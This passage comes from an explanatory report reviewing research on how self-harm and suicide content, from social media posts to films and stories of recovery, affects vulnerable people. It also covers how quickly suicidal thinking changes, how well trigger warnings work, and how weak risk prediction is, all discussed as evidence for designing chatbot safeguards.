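The Australian percentage also depends on who is counted. The 16.9 percent is 91 people, or 5 percent of everyone in the survey who had seen such content. Of these people, 63 said they had self-harmed in the same way the content showed, or a similar way. In the UK survey, 75.8 percent of those with a history of self-harm said the same. All of these figures depend on people's own judgment of what influenced them.

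The UK survey also found that people respond differently to the same safeguard. About 91 percent said they would be likely to click on a post that a platform had blurred or covered with a warning. When the warning specifically mentioned self-harm, 37 percent said it would make them more likely to click and 35 percent said less likely. Around a fifth of respondents had had a post removed because it showed healed scars, and about 90 percent of those who rated the experience called it harmful or extremely harmful.

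### What a second wave adds

*Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (2019), by Arendt, Scherr and Romer, was the only study in the 2023 review that followed people over time. The researchers surveyed 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and 729 of them again a month later. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the participants came from internet gaming sites, and over 80 percent were women. About 43 percent had seen self-harm content on Instagram, most often by accident. Asked whether they had self-harmed in the same or a similar way after seeing it, 32.5 percent said yes.

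People who had seen such content by May reported more self-harm and suicidality in June. The order of events is clearer than in a single survey, because self-harm in June cannot explain what someone saw in May. The researchers also accounted for exposure through other media, friends and family, so the influence of a friend who self-harms does not by itself explain the result.

As in the studies of friends, though, people who saw the content may already have differed from people who didn't. Comparing only people who were equally distressed in May would help, but some of them might have been getting worse at the time and others getting better.

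Accidental exposure also predicted later self-harm, which is some evidence that the link doesn't come entirely from distressed people seeking out such images. But on social media, vulnerable users may be more likely to see self-harm content by accident. Robinson and colleagues note that recommendation algorithms show more of it to people who have looked for help with self-harm before, even when they are no longer searching.

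The survey took place before Instagram announced that it would reduce graphic images of self-harm, Penn Today reported. Arendt told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that less graphic posts might be harmless or even help people in distress. The panel therefore provides better evidence on the effects of graphic depictions than on those of discussions of distress or stories of recovery.

### Recording what is on the screen

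Surveys depend on people remembering what they saw, so some researchers now record it directly. For *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing* (2025), Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues asked 79 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behavior to install an app that took a screenshot every five seconds while they used their phones. The app collected about 7.5 million screenshots over 28 days. Participants also received six short questionnaires a day about their suicidal thoughts. Words from a list developed for a crisis line appeared on their screens more often around the times they reported suicidal thoughts.

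This does not show that reading such words caused the ideation. The count included both messages participants typed and text they read, and a person already thinking about suicide may write or search for those words. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (2026), Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues used the same recordings to train AI models on the screenshots from the two hours before each questionnaire. For people whose earlier data the models had seen, the models ranked a moment with ideation above a moment without it 83 percent of the time. For new people, they did no better than chance. The researchers were trying to detect ideation. To measure how self-harm content affects it, they would have to separate what people saw from what they wrote, and compare how the same person felt before and after seeing it.

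Doing this with teenagers is even harder because, according to *Improving the Science of Adolescent Social Media and Mental Health*, screenshots can capture illegal material and other teenagers who never agreed to take part. Researchers can instead ask young people to donate their account data, but these data often show what someone posted or liked and miss what they scrolled past. One study that the Medical Research Foundation describes examined what young people posted in the 14 days around an episode of self-harm, not what they had seen. *The Social media, smartphone use and Self-harm in Young People (3S-YP) study* follows young people in contact with UK mental health services over time, so it is better suited than a single survey to finding out what came first.

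None of these results isolates the effect of AI-generated content. The Instagram panel and the UK survey predate ChatGPT. The Australian team did not examine what kind of content people had seen, and the screenshot analyses did not distinguish a chatbot's answers from other text on the phone.

How far the findings apply to a chatbot's story depends on the mechanism. Belonging and competition need other people, and a private story has no commenters to admire a wound or offer comfort. Imitation, triggered urges and relief need only the depiction, so they could work much as they do on social media. Limited evidence that pictures affect viewers more than words gives some support to OpenAI's practice of blocking self-harm images for everyone while allowing written stories for adults.

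## Who is affected more, and in which direction?

The same image can strengthen one viewer's urge to self-harm and deter another from it. To personalize a safeguard, a chatbot would need a marker it can observe beforehand that distinguishes these two viewers. Researchers have looked at past self-harm or suicidal thoughts, age, sex, and how much viewers resemble or identify with the person portrayed. Social isolation is another plausible marker, but there is much less evidence on it.

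In 2013 the communication researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter proposed a general model of such markers, the Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model. Some markers are dispositional, such as sex, temperament and mood. Others are developmental, meaning they change with age, or social, such as family and friends. A marker can influence both what people choose to see and how they respond to it in thought, emotion or bodily arousal. A depressed teenager may look for stories about self-harm more often than her classmates, react more strongly to each one, or both.

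Only the stronger reaction is susceptibility. A survey that finds more harm among depressed teenagers can't easily separate the two, but an experiment can, because the researchers decide who sees what. They look for an interaction, which is a difference between two effects:

interaction = effect on more vulnerable people − effect on less vulnerable people

Each effect is itself a comparison between people who saw the content and similar people who saw something else. A researcher who tests twenty irrelevant markers should expect about one to look significant by chance. A test planned in advance is therefore stronger evidence than one chosen after seeing the data.

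### A film that ends in suicide

In the most direct experiment on harmful content, *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content*, Till and Strauss randomly assigned 95 adults in Vienna to watch one of three dramas about a person who considers suicide. In *'Night, Mother*, the main character kills herself. In *A Single Man*, the main character overcomes his crisis and then dies of a heart attack, and *Elizabethtown* ends happily. Before and after the film, viewers rated the importance of various reasons for not killing themselves. The researchers reversed these ratings to get a suicidality score, so a higher score means weaker reasons for living.

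Across all viewers, the three films did not differ in their effect on suicidality. The researchers also split the sample at the median of initial suicidality to see whether the effect depended on it. Among people who watched *'Night, Mother*, the average score in the more suicidal half rose from 97.2 to 103.9, while in the less suicidal half it hardly changed.

The evidence for this important result is thin. The published averages imply that the group whose score rose by 6.7 points had only 11 people. The researchers had turned away anyone with a score of 106 or more, so these 11 were not seriously suicidal by the study's standard. Scores also rose by 4.4 points among the more suicidal viewers of *A Single Man*. That increase was not statistically significant, but it is close enough to 6.7 that the suicide at the end of *'Night, Mother* may have contributed little to the rise.

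Mood fell by 6 points among the less suicidal viewers of *'Night, Mother* and by 2 points among the more suicidal viewers, whose drop was not significant. Yet the less suicidal viewers became no more suicidal, and their sense of self-worth rose slightly. If this pattern is real, a chatbot that used sadness after a story to identify users at risk would flag the wrong ones.

An earlier Vienna experiment found no increase in suicidality among people who were not already suicidal. Till and Niederkrotenthaler, in *Suicide in Films*, showed 154 such adults a film about suicide, a censored version of it or a drama without a suicide. Mood worsened, but life satisfaction and self-esteem rose and suicidality fell. These changes were similar in all three groups, so the suicide in the film probably did not cause them, and censoring it made no detectable difference.

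### Stories of recovery

Experiments on hopeful content are larger and more numerous. Three of them tested whether the effect depends on a person's vulnerability at the start:

- Till, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Beneficial and harmful effects of educative suicide prevention websites*, gave adults ten minutes to browse either a prevention website or one about the Austrian boy scouts.
- Braun, Till and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, showed teenagers a video in which a 17-year-old boy describes his suicidal crisis and how he got help, or a video of the same boy talking about nutrition.
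- Arendt, Till and colleagues, in *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, showed adults ten posts by a fictitious influencer who had survived a suicide attempt, or ten posts about boy scouts.

| Trial | Participants | Was the test of vulnerability planned? | Result for suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Till and colleagues | 161 adults | Added during the trial, before analysis | Improvement only in the half with more ideation at the start (p = 0.032) |
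| Braun and colleagues | 299 people aged 14 to 19 | Yes | No significant difference by vulnerability |
| Arendt and colleagues | 354 adults | Yes | Larger fall in people with more ideation, none in the lowest third |

All three used versions of the same reasons-for-living questionnaire, scored from 1 to 6. In the website trial, ideation in the more vulnerable half fell by 0.18 points immediately after browsing, compared with 0.03 in the control group. A week later the falls were 0.17 and 0.10, so the advantage over controls had shrunk from 0.15 points to 0.07. Over the same week, ideation in the less vulnerable half rose by 0.08 while it fell by 0.04 in their controls. By then, the gap between the two halves came at least as much from a slight worsening in the less vulnerable half as from an improvement in the more vulnerable half.

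The influencer experiment had the largest effect. Average ideation fell from 2.03 to 1.33 among people who saw the hopeful posts and barely changed among the others. Each additional point of ideation at the start was associated with an extra drop of 0.59. But this pattern is partly due to the scale, which has a minimum score of 1. The third of participants who showed no benefit had started at 1.16 or lower, so they had almost no room to improve. Participants also read in the posts that they were worth keeping alive, and minutes later rated how important such beliefs were to them, so some may simply have repeated what they had just read.

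In the teenagers' trial, the video lowered ideation by 0.09 points more than the control video. The difference was the same size four weeks later, but no longer statistically significant. Vulnerability made no detectable difference to the video's effect, but the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could easily have missed a small one.

*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined individual records from several such trials, including the website trial but not the other two in the table. The main analysis covered 569 vulnerable people in six trials. Those who saw a story of recovery ended with slightly less suicidal ideation than those who saw something unrelated, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). Across all 1,138 people in the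 same six trials, the difference was only 0.06 and could have been due to chance. The vulnerable people made up half of this larger group, so the other half probably gained nothing on average, and some may have got slightly worse.

The team had registered a plan to compare people by vulnerability but later decided to focus on the vulnerable group, so it never formally tested whether the two groups differed. The individual trials give some evidence that they did. In all six, the estimate was more favorable for vulnerable people than for all participants combined, though only very slightly in one. Members of the review team had run every trial, all in Austria or Australia.

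The trials also defined "vulnerable" loosely. In three of the six, it meant anyone whose suicidal ideation was in the upper half of the sample, which in the website trial consisted largely of university students and their friends and family. In another, it meant people who identified strongly with the person in the article. The trial closest to clinical risk recruited 266 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt and gave some of them a newspaper article about a person who had overcome a crisis. A week later, suicidal ideation was 0.39 standard deviations lower among the 41 readers in the pooled analysis than among the 48 people in the control group, but the interval ran from a reduction of 0.81 to an increase of 0.03. Only 21 of these 89 people had attempted suicide in the past year, too few to tell whether the article helped or harmed that group.

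The meta-analysis included only stories without fatal or near-fatal suicidal behavior. Its results therefore support giving vulnerable people stories about getting through a crisis, but do not show how stories that also depict a serious attempt affect them.

### One story, opposite effects on patients

All these trials took place outside hospitals. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar article on 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital. Half read an interview with a person who had prepared for a suicide attempt but called a crisis line instead. The others read about a citizens' campaign to rebuild a railway track.

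The 99 patients with mood disorders, such as depression, benefited slightly. A week later, their ideation was 0.17 points lower than that of similar patients in the control group. Immediately after reading, the 73 patients with other diagnoses had ideation 0.24 points higher than their controls. The interaction between article and diagnosis was significant at both times and stronger after a week.

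The researchers didn't predict this split. They expected the article to help patients in general and looked at diagnosis as an exploratory question. They also report the harm inconsistently, giving a confidence interval that excludes zero (0.06 to 0.42) in the abstract but calling the effect just short of statistical significance in the discussion. They found no clear pattern in which other diagnoses were associated with worsening. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

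If this finding holds, it is a serious problem for any system that sorts users by risk. Both groups were psychiatric inpatients, so a risk score would probably have put most of them at the same end of the scale, but the same hopeful story moved them in opposite directions. Responses also vary among people who seek help online. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 106 users of a moderated forum on a Dutch suicide prevention platform. About 35 percent felt better after using it, 12 percent felt worse and 53 percent noticed no change.

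### Seeing oneself in the character

Similarity is what a reader and a character have in common. Identification is the reader's sense of sharing the character's feelings or point of view. *Who Identifies with Suicidal Film Characters* (Till, Herberth and colleagues, 2013) cites the psychologist Albert Bandura's suggestion that people identify with those they see as similar to themselves in sex, race, age or attractiveness.

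In the Vienna film experiment, viewers who were more suicidal beforehand identified more with the woman who dies in *'Night, Mother* (a correlation of 0.44), and suicidality rose most among those who were both more suicidal and more identified with her. There was no such link for the other two films. In the earlier experiment, too, viewers who identified more with the main character had worse reactions.

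University of Michigan researchers asked 87 young people aged 10 to 17 about the first season of the series *13 Reasons Why*. All had come to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behavior. About half had watched at least one episode. Of the 41 viewers who answered a question about their own suicide risk, 21 (51 percent) believed the series had increased it to some degree. Those who identified more with Hannah, the girl who dies, were more likely to believe this. The correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.31 for Clay, the classmate who survives her.

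We can learn little about overall harm from the 51 percent, because the question didn't let viewers answer that the series had lowered their risk. A related question allowed answers in both directions, and twelve viewers said the series had made them more likely to talk to someone about their problems, while twelve said less likely. All the participants were in an emergency department when they answered, and some may have been looking for an explanation of why they were there.

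Identification can also be associated with benefit. In the trial by Braun and colleagues, teenagers who identified more with the boy who recovered had less suicidal ideation after the video. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* describes another Austrian trial, which tested videos of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people talking about overcoming difficulties. It found small improvements in suicidal ideation among transgender and nonbinary viewers, who could recognize their own situation in some of the stories.

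Identification may therefore strengthen a story's effect, whether good or bad. It could also partly reflect baseline risk. In the emergency department, young people with more suicidal thoughts identified more with Hannah, so they might have rated the series as more harmful even if they hadn't identified with her. The researchers could only measure identification after people had seen the story, which is too late for a chatbot deciding whether to write it.

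Similarity between the user and the character is easier to know in advance, particularly when the user asks for it. A film has the same main character for every viewer, but the fifteen-year-old can ask a chatbot for a story about a girl her age, with a family and problems like hers. If identifying with a character strengthens the story's effect, such a request makes the ending matter more.

### Age, sex and isolation

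Some of the studies that can't establish cause find large age differences. The odds of saying that online content had led them to self-harm were about four times as high among young Australians as among older adults, and the increase in suicides that researchers linked to *13 Reasons Why* appeared only in young people. But the series is about teenagers, so the pattern might reflect similarity to the characters rather than youth itself. After a German television series in the 1980s portrayed the suicide of a 19-year-old male student, suicides by the method shown rose significantly among men aged 15 to 29, which could also reflect either their age or their similarity to the character.

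The experiments hardly test the effect of age. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 82 participants under 18 as in their whole sample, but they had no adults over 19 for comparison. In a Netflix-commissioned survey of viewers aged 13 to 22, the younger ones were especially sensitive to the intensity of the scenes of suicide and sexual assault. The Vienna film experiment suggests that finding a scene too intense is different from becoming suicidal because of it.

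Sex seems to be a poor predictor of who is affected more. The researchers found no difference in the effect on suicidal ideation between male and female psychiatric patients, or between the teenage boys and girls. In an additional analysis of the influencer experiment, the benefit was somewhat larger in women (p = 0.051), though the researchers had suspected a larger benefit in men because the influencer was a man. Girls who saw the teenagers' video became more willing than boys to seek help in general, but not from professionals.

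None of these experiments tested social isolation. In the emergency department study, 84 percent of viewers had watched the series alone and 34 percent had discussed it with a parent, compared with 71 percent of US viewers in the Netflix survey. These figures don't show that isolated viewers do worse, because too few participants had watched in company for a useful comparison, and 80 percent had talked to friends about the series. Many people also say they look for self-harm content online because they have nobody to talk to. In Valkenburg and Peter's model, that is evidence that isolation affects what people choose to see, but it may or may not also change how they react.

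### Viewers who stopped partway

Two surveys about the first season of *13 Reasons Why* seemed to contradict each other. In one, viewers who had been suicidal before watching said their mood had got worse. In the other, which included only people who had finished the season, viewers with earlier suicidal thoughts were more likely to say these thoughts had decreased than increased.

In *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2*, Arendt, Scherr and colleagues tested whether finishing the season makes a difference. Their 729 participants appear to be the same young adults as in the Instagram panel, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence. The first survey took place shortly before the second season came out in May 2018, and the follow-up about a month after. By then, 290 participants had watched none of the season, 225 had watched part and 214 had watched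 all of it.

As the researchers predicted, people who stopped partway fared worse than the rest. Their suicide risk score was about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, adjusted for their score before the release. They were also less optimistic and reported more self-harm and suicidal ideation. The researchers treated current students as a high-risk group because students had more often stopped partway through the first season and had higher suicide risk. Unexpectedly, students who finished the second season reported less self-harm and ideation than students who watched none of it. Among people who were not students, the differences in self-harm and ideation were not significant.

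Past suicidal thoughts, the obvious marker, did little to predict how the series affected viewers. The only difference the researchers found was that people who had ever seriously considered suicide became more accepting of it if they watched only part of the season.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *‘13 Reasons Why’ and Young Adults’ Risk of Suicide*, the sociologist Anna Mueller calls these findings the strongest evidence to date that the series can harm some young people, and says it may help others. Viewers who finished the second season may have benefited because it has more hopeful scenes than the first, including some in the last episode. Most of those who stopped had watched only four of the 13 episodes, so they would have experienced the distress without seeing the hopeful ending.

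A simpler explanation is that the series affects nobody. Suppose some viewers were becoming more distressed in those weeks for other reasons. They would be more likely to give up on a bleak drama, while those who were doing well would carry on. The people who stopped would then look worse than those who finished. The finishers would also look better than the people who never started, since the latter would include both people who were becoming more distressed and people who were doing well.

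Arendt and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for how people were doing before the release and by matching groups with similar characteristics. Neither method can account for distress that began after the first survey. In the matched groups, people who stopped watching had a higher suicide risk than those who finished. Their risk was not significantly higher than that of people who watched nothing, which is the comparison that would show harm from the series.

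The size of the apparent benefit is also suspicious. The published coefficients imply that the odds of recent self-harm were nearly 80 percent lower in students who finished than in students who never watched. Few treatments could reduce the odds that much, and it is hard to believe that a television drama could. The researchers reply that any explanation based on differences between finishers and other students must also explain why finishers did better than students who never watched. Sorting by distress would explain this, particularly in a group that was more distressed to begin with.

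The emergency department study fits this explanation less well, because young people who had finished the first season were no less depressed or suicidal than the others. The others included people who had never watched as well as those who had stopped, so the comparison is a weak test. Distress probably still caused much of the stopping, but the survey can't show how much the stopping or the series contributed to the distress.

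Even so, stopping may be a useful warning sign. A chatbot could detect when a user stops partway through a story, but by then it would already have written the part that upset them.

Netflix had put a warning at the start of the first episode so that viewers could decide for themselves whether to watch. Among people who had been interested in the new season and knew it was out, 94 percent of those who saw the warning watched at least some of the season, compared with 74 percent of those who did not see it. The researchers suggest that the warning may have worked as an advertisement. Another possible explanation is that people had usually started the first episode when they saw the warning. Those who said the warning had affected their viewing were somewhat less likely to finish than people who had not seen it (34 percent against 40 percent). There was no good evidence that the warning kept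 vulnerable viewers away.

### Different content for the same person

Past or present suicidal thoughts remain the best-supported marker of who is affected more, but the direction of the effect depends on the content. In the Vienna film experiment, suicidality among the more suicidal viewers rose by 6.7 points after the film that ends in suicide and fell by 1.2 points after the one that ends happily, although the fall was not statistically significant. The recovery trials suggest that hopeful stories help more suicidal people the most, and help people with few suicidal thoughts little or not at all.

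A single resilience score can't represent this. If a system withholds every story about suicide from people with low scores, the fifteen-year-old in crisis is kept from the harmful scene but also from the account of recovery, which is more likely to help her than to help the novelist. If the system instead lowers its safeguards as scores rise, it offers more hopeful stories to people who are less likely to benefit from them.

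The system would work better if it made a separate prediction for each kind of content. The girl's suicidal thoughts are a reason to be cautious about showing her a graphic scene, but a reason to offer her a story about someone who got through a crisis. The story may be a bad choice if she resembles the patients without mood disorders, whose suicidal thoughts increased after they read that kind of story.

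## Does a person's vulnerability stay the same over time?

A chatbot can only take a user's suicidal thoughts into account if it knows about them when the request arrives. Psychologists call a characteristic a trait if it differs between people but changes little within each person, and a state if people pass in and out of it. A stored user profile treats vulnerability as a trait, because the system records it one day and relies on it later. Suppose the system classes the novelist as resilient in March, when he is well. If his marriage ends in October, his profile will still label him resilient when he asks for a scene of self-harm.

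Most characteristics are part trait and part state. By measuring the same people many times, researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between people:

intraclass correlation = variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation within people)

Winstone, Heron and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors*, give two hypothetical examples. If 83 percent of the variation in a characteristic is between people and 17 percent is within them, the characteristic is mostly a trait. If 26 percent is between people and 74 percent is within them, it is mostly a state.

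### Surveys several times a day

Ecological momentary assessment means asking people short questions about how they feel during daily life, usually by phone and often several times a day. Participants describe the present moment, so their answers depend less on memory. Winstone and colleagues reviewed 53 such studies of factors related to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The median study had 54 participants and lasted two weeks.

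*Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) used the method with 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year, followed for 28 days, and 36 psychiatric inpatients, followed during their stay. Four times a day, the researchers asked how strongly participants wanted to kill themselves, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge.

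In the first group, 29 percent of ratings differed from the one four to eight hours earlier by at least one standard deviation of that person's own scores, as did 28 percent in the second group. Nearly everyone had at least one change of that size. Among the adults outside hospital, the typical change was about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 12. Someone who scored a point above their own average was likely to be only about 0.4 points above it at the next survey.

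Hopelessness and loneliness also rose and fell within hours, and they tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were. But once the researchers accounted for current suicidal thoughts, neither helped predict the next rating of those thoughts. Detecting a user's hopelessness may therefore help a chatbot judge how the user feels now, but do little to help it predict how they will feel that evening.

Surveys hours apart can miss an episode of suicidal thinking that starts and ends between them, so *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) also used bursts of surveys ten minutes apart. The 105 participants, all adults with suicidal thoughts in the past week, completed 20,255 surveys over 42 days. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average.

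The estimate depends heavily on how often researchers survey participants. A period of severe desire to die by suicide seemed to last 9.5 hours based on the ordinary surveys alone, 1.4 hours based on the bursts alone, and 2.8 hours based on all the data. Of the 31 people who reported a high-risk moment, six did so only during a burst. Participants also left more than half of the surveys unanswered, and nobody knows how they felt at those times.

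### Differences that last

Even with these rapid changes, some people are more likely than others to become suicidal. In the study by Kleiman and colleagues, differences between people accounted for 53 percent of the variation in suicidal thoughts among adults who had attempted suicide and 67 percent among inpatients. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites another study in which they accounted for 75 percent of the variation in passive ideation, such as wishing to be dead, and 64 percent in active ideation, such as thinking of killing oneself. The share would probably be higher in the general population, where many people never think about suicide.

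Some of these differences persist for years. *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2023) notes that about a third of people with suicidal ideation still have it two years later. Past behavior can remain informative even longer. *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics* (Rogers, Bozzay and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of adolescents that lasted four to six years. Those who had seriously wished to die and had spent more than an hour planning their last attempt were over five times as likely to attempt suicide again.

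A history of self-harm helps to show who is likely to have further crises, but not on which day they will happen. The surveys show how quickly a crisis can come and go.

A profile would often be weeks or months old, and there is less evidence about how vulnerability changes over that time. Rogers and colleagues interviewed adults in a psychiatric hospital and then followed 249 of them after discharge. They asked how often suicidal thoughts came at the worst point of the past month, how long the thoughts lasted, how intense they were and how well the person could control them. Answers about frequency, duration and intensity correlated only weakly (0.20 to 0.38) with answers to the same questions three weeks and six months later.

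Control was somewhat more stable over three weeks, with a correlation of 0.50. Each step toward less control on a five-point scale raised the odds of a suicide attempt in those weeks by 80 percent (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.89). At the six-month follow-up, poor control no longer predicted more attempts, and in one analysis it predicted fewer. The researchers tested four characteristics, so the three-week result could be due to chance.

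### When the same content has a different effect

Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, but that does not prove people's reactions to content change as fast. More than half of respondents to the UK survey said the effect of self-harm content depended on their emotions at the time. *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* (Haime, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 people in the UK, aged 16 to 52, who had all self-harmed. The researchers planned three interviews with each person over six months, with daily diaries in between.

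Twelve of the 14 participants said they wanted different content depending on their mood or mental state. One supported other people online on good days and looked for support on bad ones. When they felt actively suicidal, a couple turned to charities, friends or family, but three went back to forums that encourage suicide.

Five people recalled harming themselves or acting on suicidal thoughts because of something they had seen online. Four participants said that online content had at first led them to self-harm and later helped to prevent it. Two of them came to use other people's images as a substitute for self-harm, one found such content relaxing, and one searched for it to delay or stop acting on suicidal thoughts. Another participant attributed the difference to growing resilience: "I've changed to deal with what the internet's providing me."

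The change did not always last or go in one direction. One person usually found that searching kept them occupied when their suicidal thoughts were most intense, but they also tried a new form of self-harm after reading about it in an online support group.

These accounts show that a person can find similar content harmful at one time and helpful at another, but they don't show how common this is. Only seven people completed all three interviews. Several described the change from memory in their first interview, and someone who was recovering for other reasons might wrongly credit the content. People who had self-harmed in the past week were also less likely to reply to the invitation, so the study probably missed many who were in crisis.

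In the experiments with films and recovery stories, researchers measured suicidality shortly before participants saw the content. The results give some support to using a recent measurement to predict who will be affected more, but the researchers did not test whether a score from a month earlier would have identified the same people.

### Can people judge their own state?

A system could ask users how they are when they make a request, instead of relying on a profile. One person whom Haime and colleagues interviewed already did a similar check on their own, asking themselves before going online whether they had the capacity to deal with what others were posting. Two others said taking part in the study had taught them to notice when they were getting worse and to step away. This suggests people can learn the skill, though the study had no comparison group.

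Judging how one will feel later is harder. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024) asked 94 adults with recent suicidal thoughts to predict each night, on scales from 0 to 10, how strong those thoughts would be the next day.

| What people predicted | Exactly right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to kill oneself | 35.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
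| Urge to kill oneself | 41.9% | 33.9% | 24.2% |
| Intent to kill oneself | 57.1% | 27.7% | 15.2% |

The errors were small on average, and people overestimated how bad they would feel more often than they underestimated it. Intent may have been easiest to predict because most people's usual answer was zero. Underestimates matter most for loosening safeguards, because a user who expects a calm day may ask for something they would avoid if they knew how they would feel. People underestimated their desire on more than a quarter of days.

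Questions about the recent past also miss some people who have had suicidal thoughts. For *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, Shin, Gratch and Cha (2025) surveyed 80 adolescents five times a day for two weeks, and 48 reported suicidal thoughts. Soon afterwards, the researchers asked these 48 about the same two weeks. In an interview, 17 denied having had any such thoughts, and 20 denied it in a written survey. Those who denied it had generally had milder and less frequent thoughts, so the questions were better at finding the more serious cases.

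Self-checks may also fail during a crisis. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had taken part in phone surveys after leaving a psychiatric hospital. Some thought the surveys could be useful in a crisis, but others doubted they would be able or willing to answer. A few also said the questions had sometimes triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, which is a reason not to ask such questions before every request.

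### Warnings and content screens

Trigger warnings tell people that upsetting material is coming. Sensitive-content screens, such as Instagram's, also blur the image until the user chooses to uncover it. Both rely on self-screening, in which vulnerable people recognize that they should not look and decide not to.

Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, cite earlier research in which about 85 percent of participants uncovered a single image hidden behind a screen. They then showed people a series of screens and found that these did not deter vulnerable people either. *Beyond the blur*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, describes similar results from a simulated Instagram feed. Most participants, including people with more symptoms of depression, uncovered the first screen they saw, and many later uncovered others.

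Bridgland and colleagues also studied warnings outside the laboratory. According to The Independent, they asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a week-long diary of the trigger warnings they saw and whether they looked at the content. Most chose to look, and PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* reports that people with a history of trauma or mental health concerns were no more likely than others to avoid it. Bridgland suggests that a warning can make content more tempting by marking it as forbidden. The warning on *13 Reasons Why* did not seem to keep vulnerable viewers away either.

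This research covers negative or upsetting content in general, not just self-harm, and much of it comes from one group of researchers. A member of the group, when asked about alternatives in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), proposed built-in tools that people could use after encountering graphic content.

People who ignore a warning may still know how they feel. Two of the people Haime and colleagues interviewed had sometimes gone back to self-harm content to make themselves feel bad as a punishment. Another had recently become able to scroll past posts with self-harm warnings, but would have looked at them a year or so earlier. The same warning may therefore become useful to a person who once ignored it.

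### How old can an assessment be?

A past suicide attempt can justify extra caution for years, but information about someone's present state goes out of date much faster. In the analysis by Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, a person's current intent to die by suicide predicted their later intent for only two to three hours. Current desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours, but the prediction weakened throughout that time. Their model assumes that the difference between a person's current and usual desire shrinks by the same proportion every hour, so if about 5 percent of the difference is left after 20 hours, half of it has gone in less than five.

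A person who reports no desire to die by suicide may also feel differently later the same day. In the same study, periods without that desire lasted 13 hours on average. The study included only people with suicidal thoughts in the past week, and these periods should last much longer in most other people. Even so, 11 of the adolescents who reported suicidal thoughts to Shin and colleagues had no history of them when they joined the study, though even slight agreement that life was not worth living counted as a suicidal thought.

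For a user with recent suicidal thoughts, a system would therefore need to assess their current state during the conversation, and assess it again if the conversation continued for hours. For other users, the evidence doesn't show how many days an assessment can safely be relied on. A system could store a history of self-harm for a long time as a reason for caution, but it should let a label such as "resilient" expire.

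Repeated checks may also reveal more than a single one. *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* (Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2021) followed 83 psychiatric inpatients, nine of whom attempted suicide in the month after discharge. A statistical model using information from admission ranked a patient who later attempted suicide above one who did not 71 percent of the time. A model based on how patients' suicidal thoughts changed during their stay did so 89 percent of the time. Adding the share of surveys each patient had left unanswered raised this to 93 percent. These figures are very uncertain because there were only nine attempts, but they are a reason not to take a skipped question as a sign that a user is safe. If a user skips a question about how they are feeling, the system should return to its default safeguards instead of relying on the last answer.

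## How well can people who will self-harm be identified in advance?

Psychologists and psychiatrists have tried for more than fifty years to predict who will self-harm or die by suicide, mostly so that clinics can give extra care to the patients at highest risk. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted a later outcome, taken from 365 studies that followed people over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome. No type of risk factor was much more accurate than the others, and accuracy had not improved in fifty years.

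One reason may be that researchers rarely tested how several factors work together. Depression might predict little by itself but much more in a person who has just left hospital and lost a job. Franklin and colleagues therefore called for a shift to machine learning, in which a computer program searches the data for combinations of factors that predict the outcome.

### Guidelines against risk scales

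Many clinics used risk scales, which sort patients into high and low risk by scoring their answers and history. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarizes research on how well these scales work for patients who have self-harmed. Most scales predicted no better than clinicians' ratings or patients' ratings of themselves, and some did considerably worse.

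In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE advises against using risk assessment tools to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or can go home. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE wants clinicians to focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* calls it "unacceptable" to keep sorting patients into fixed risk levels. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings could still contain some information even though they missed most of these deaths. If staff had rated 90 percent of all their patients as low or no risk, those patients would have died by suicide at about 0.9 times the average rate, and the others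 at twice the average.

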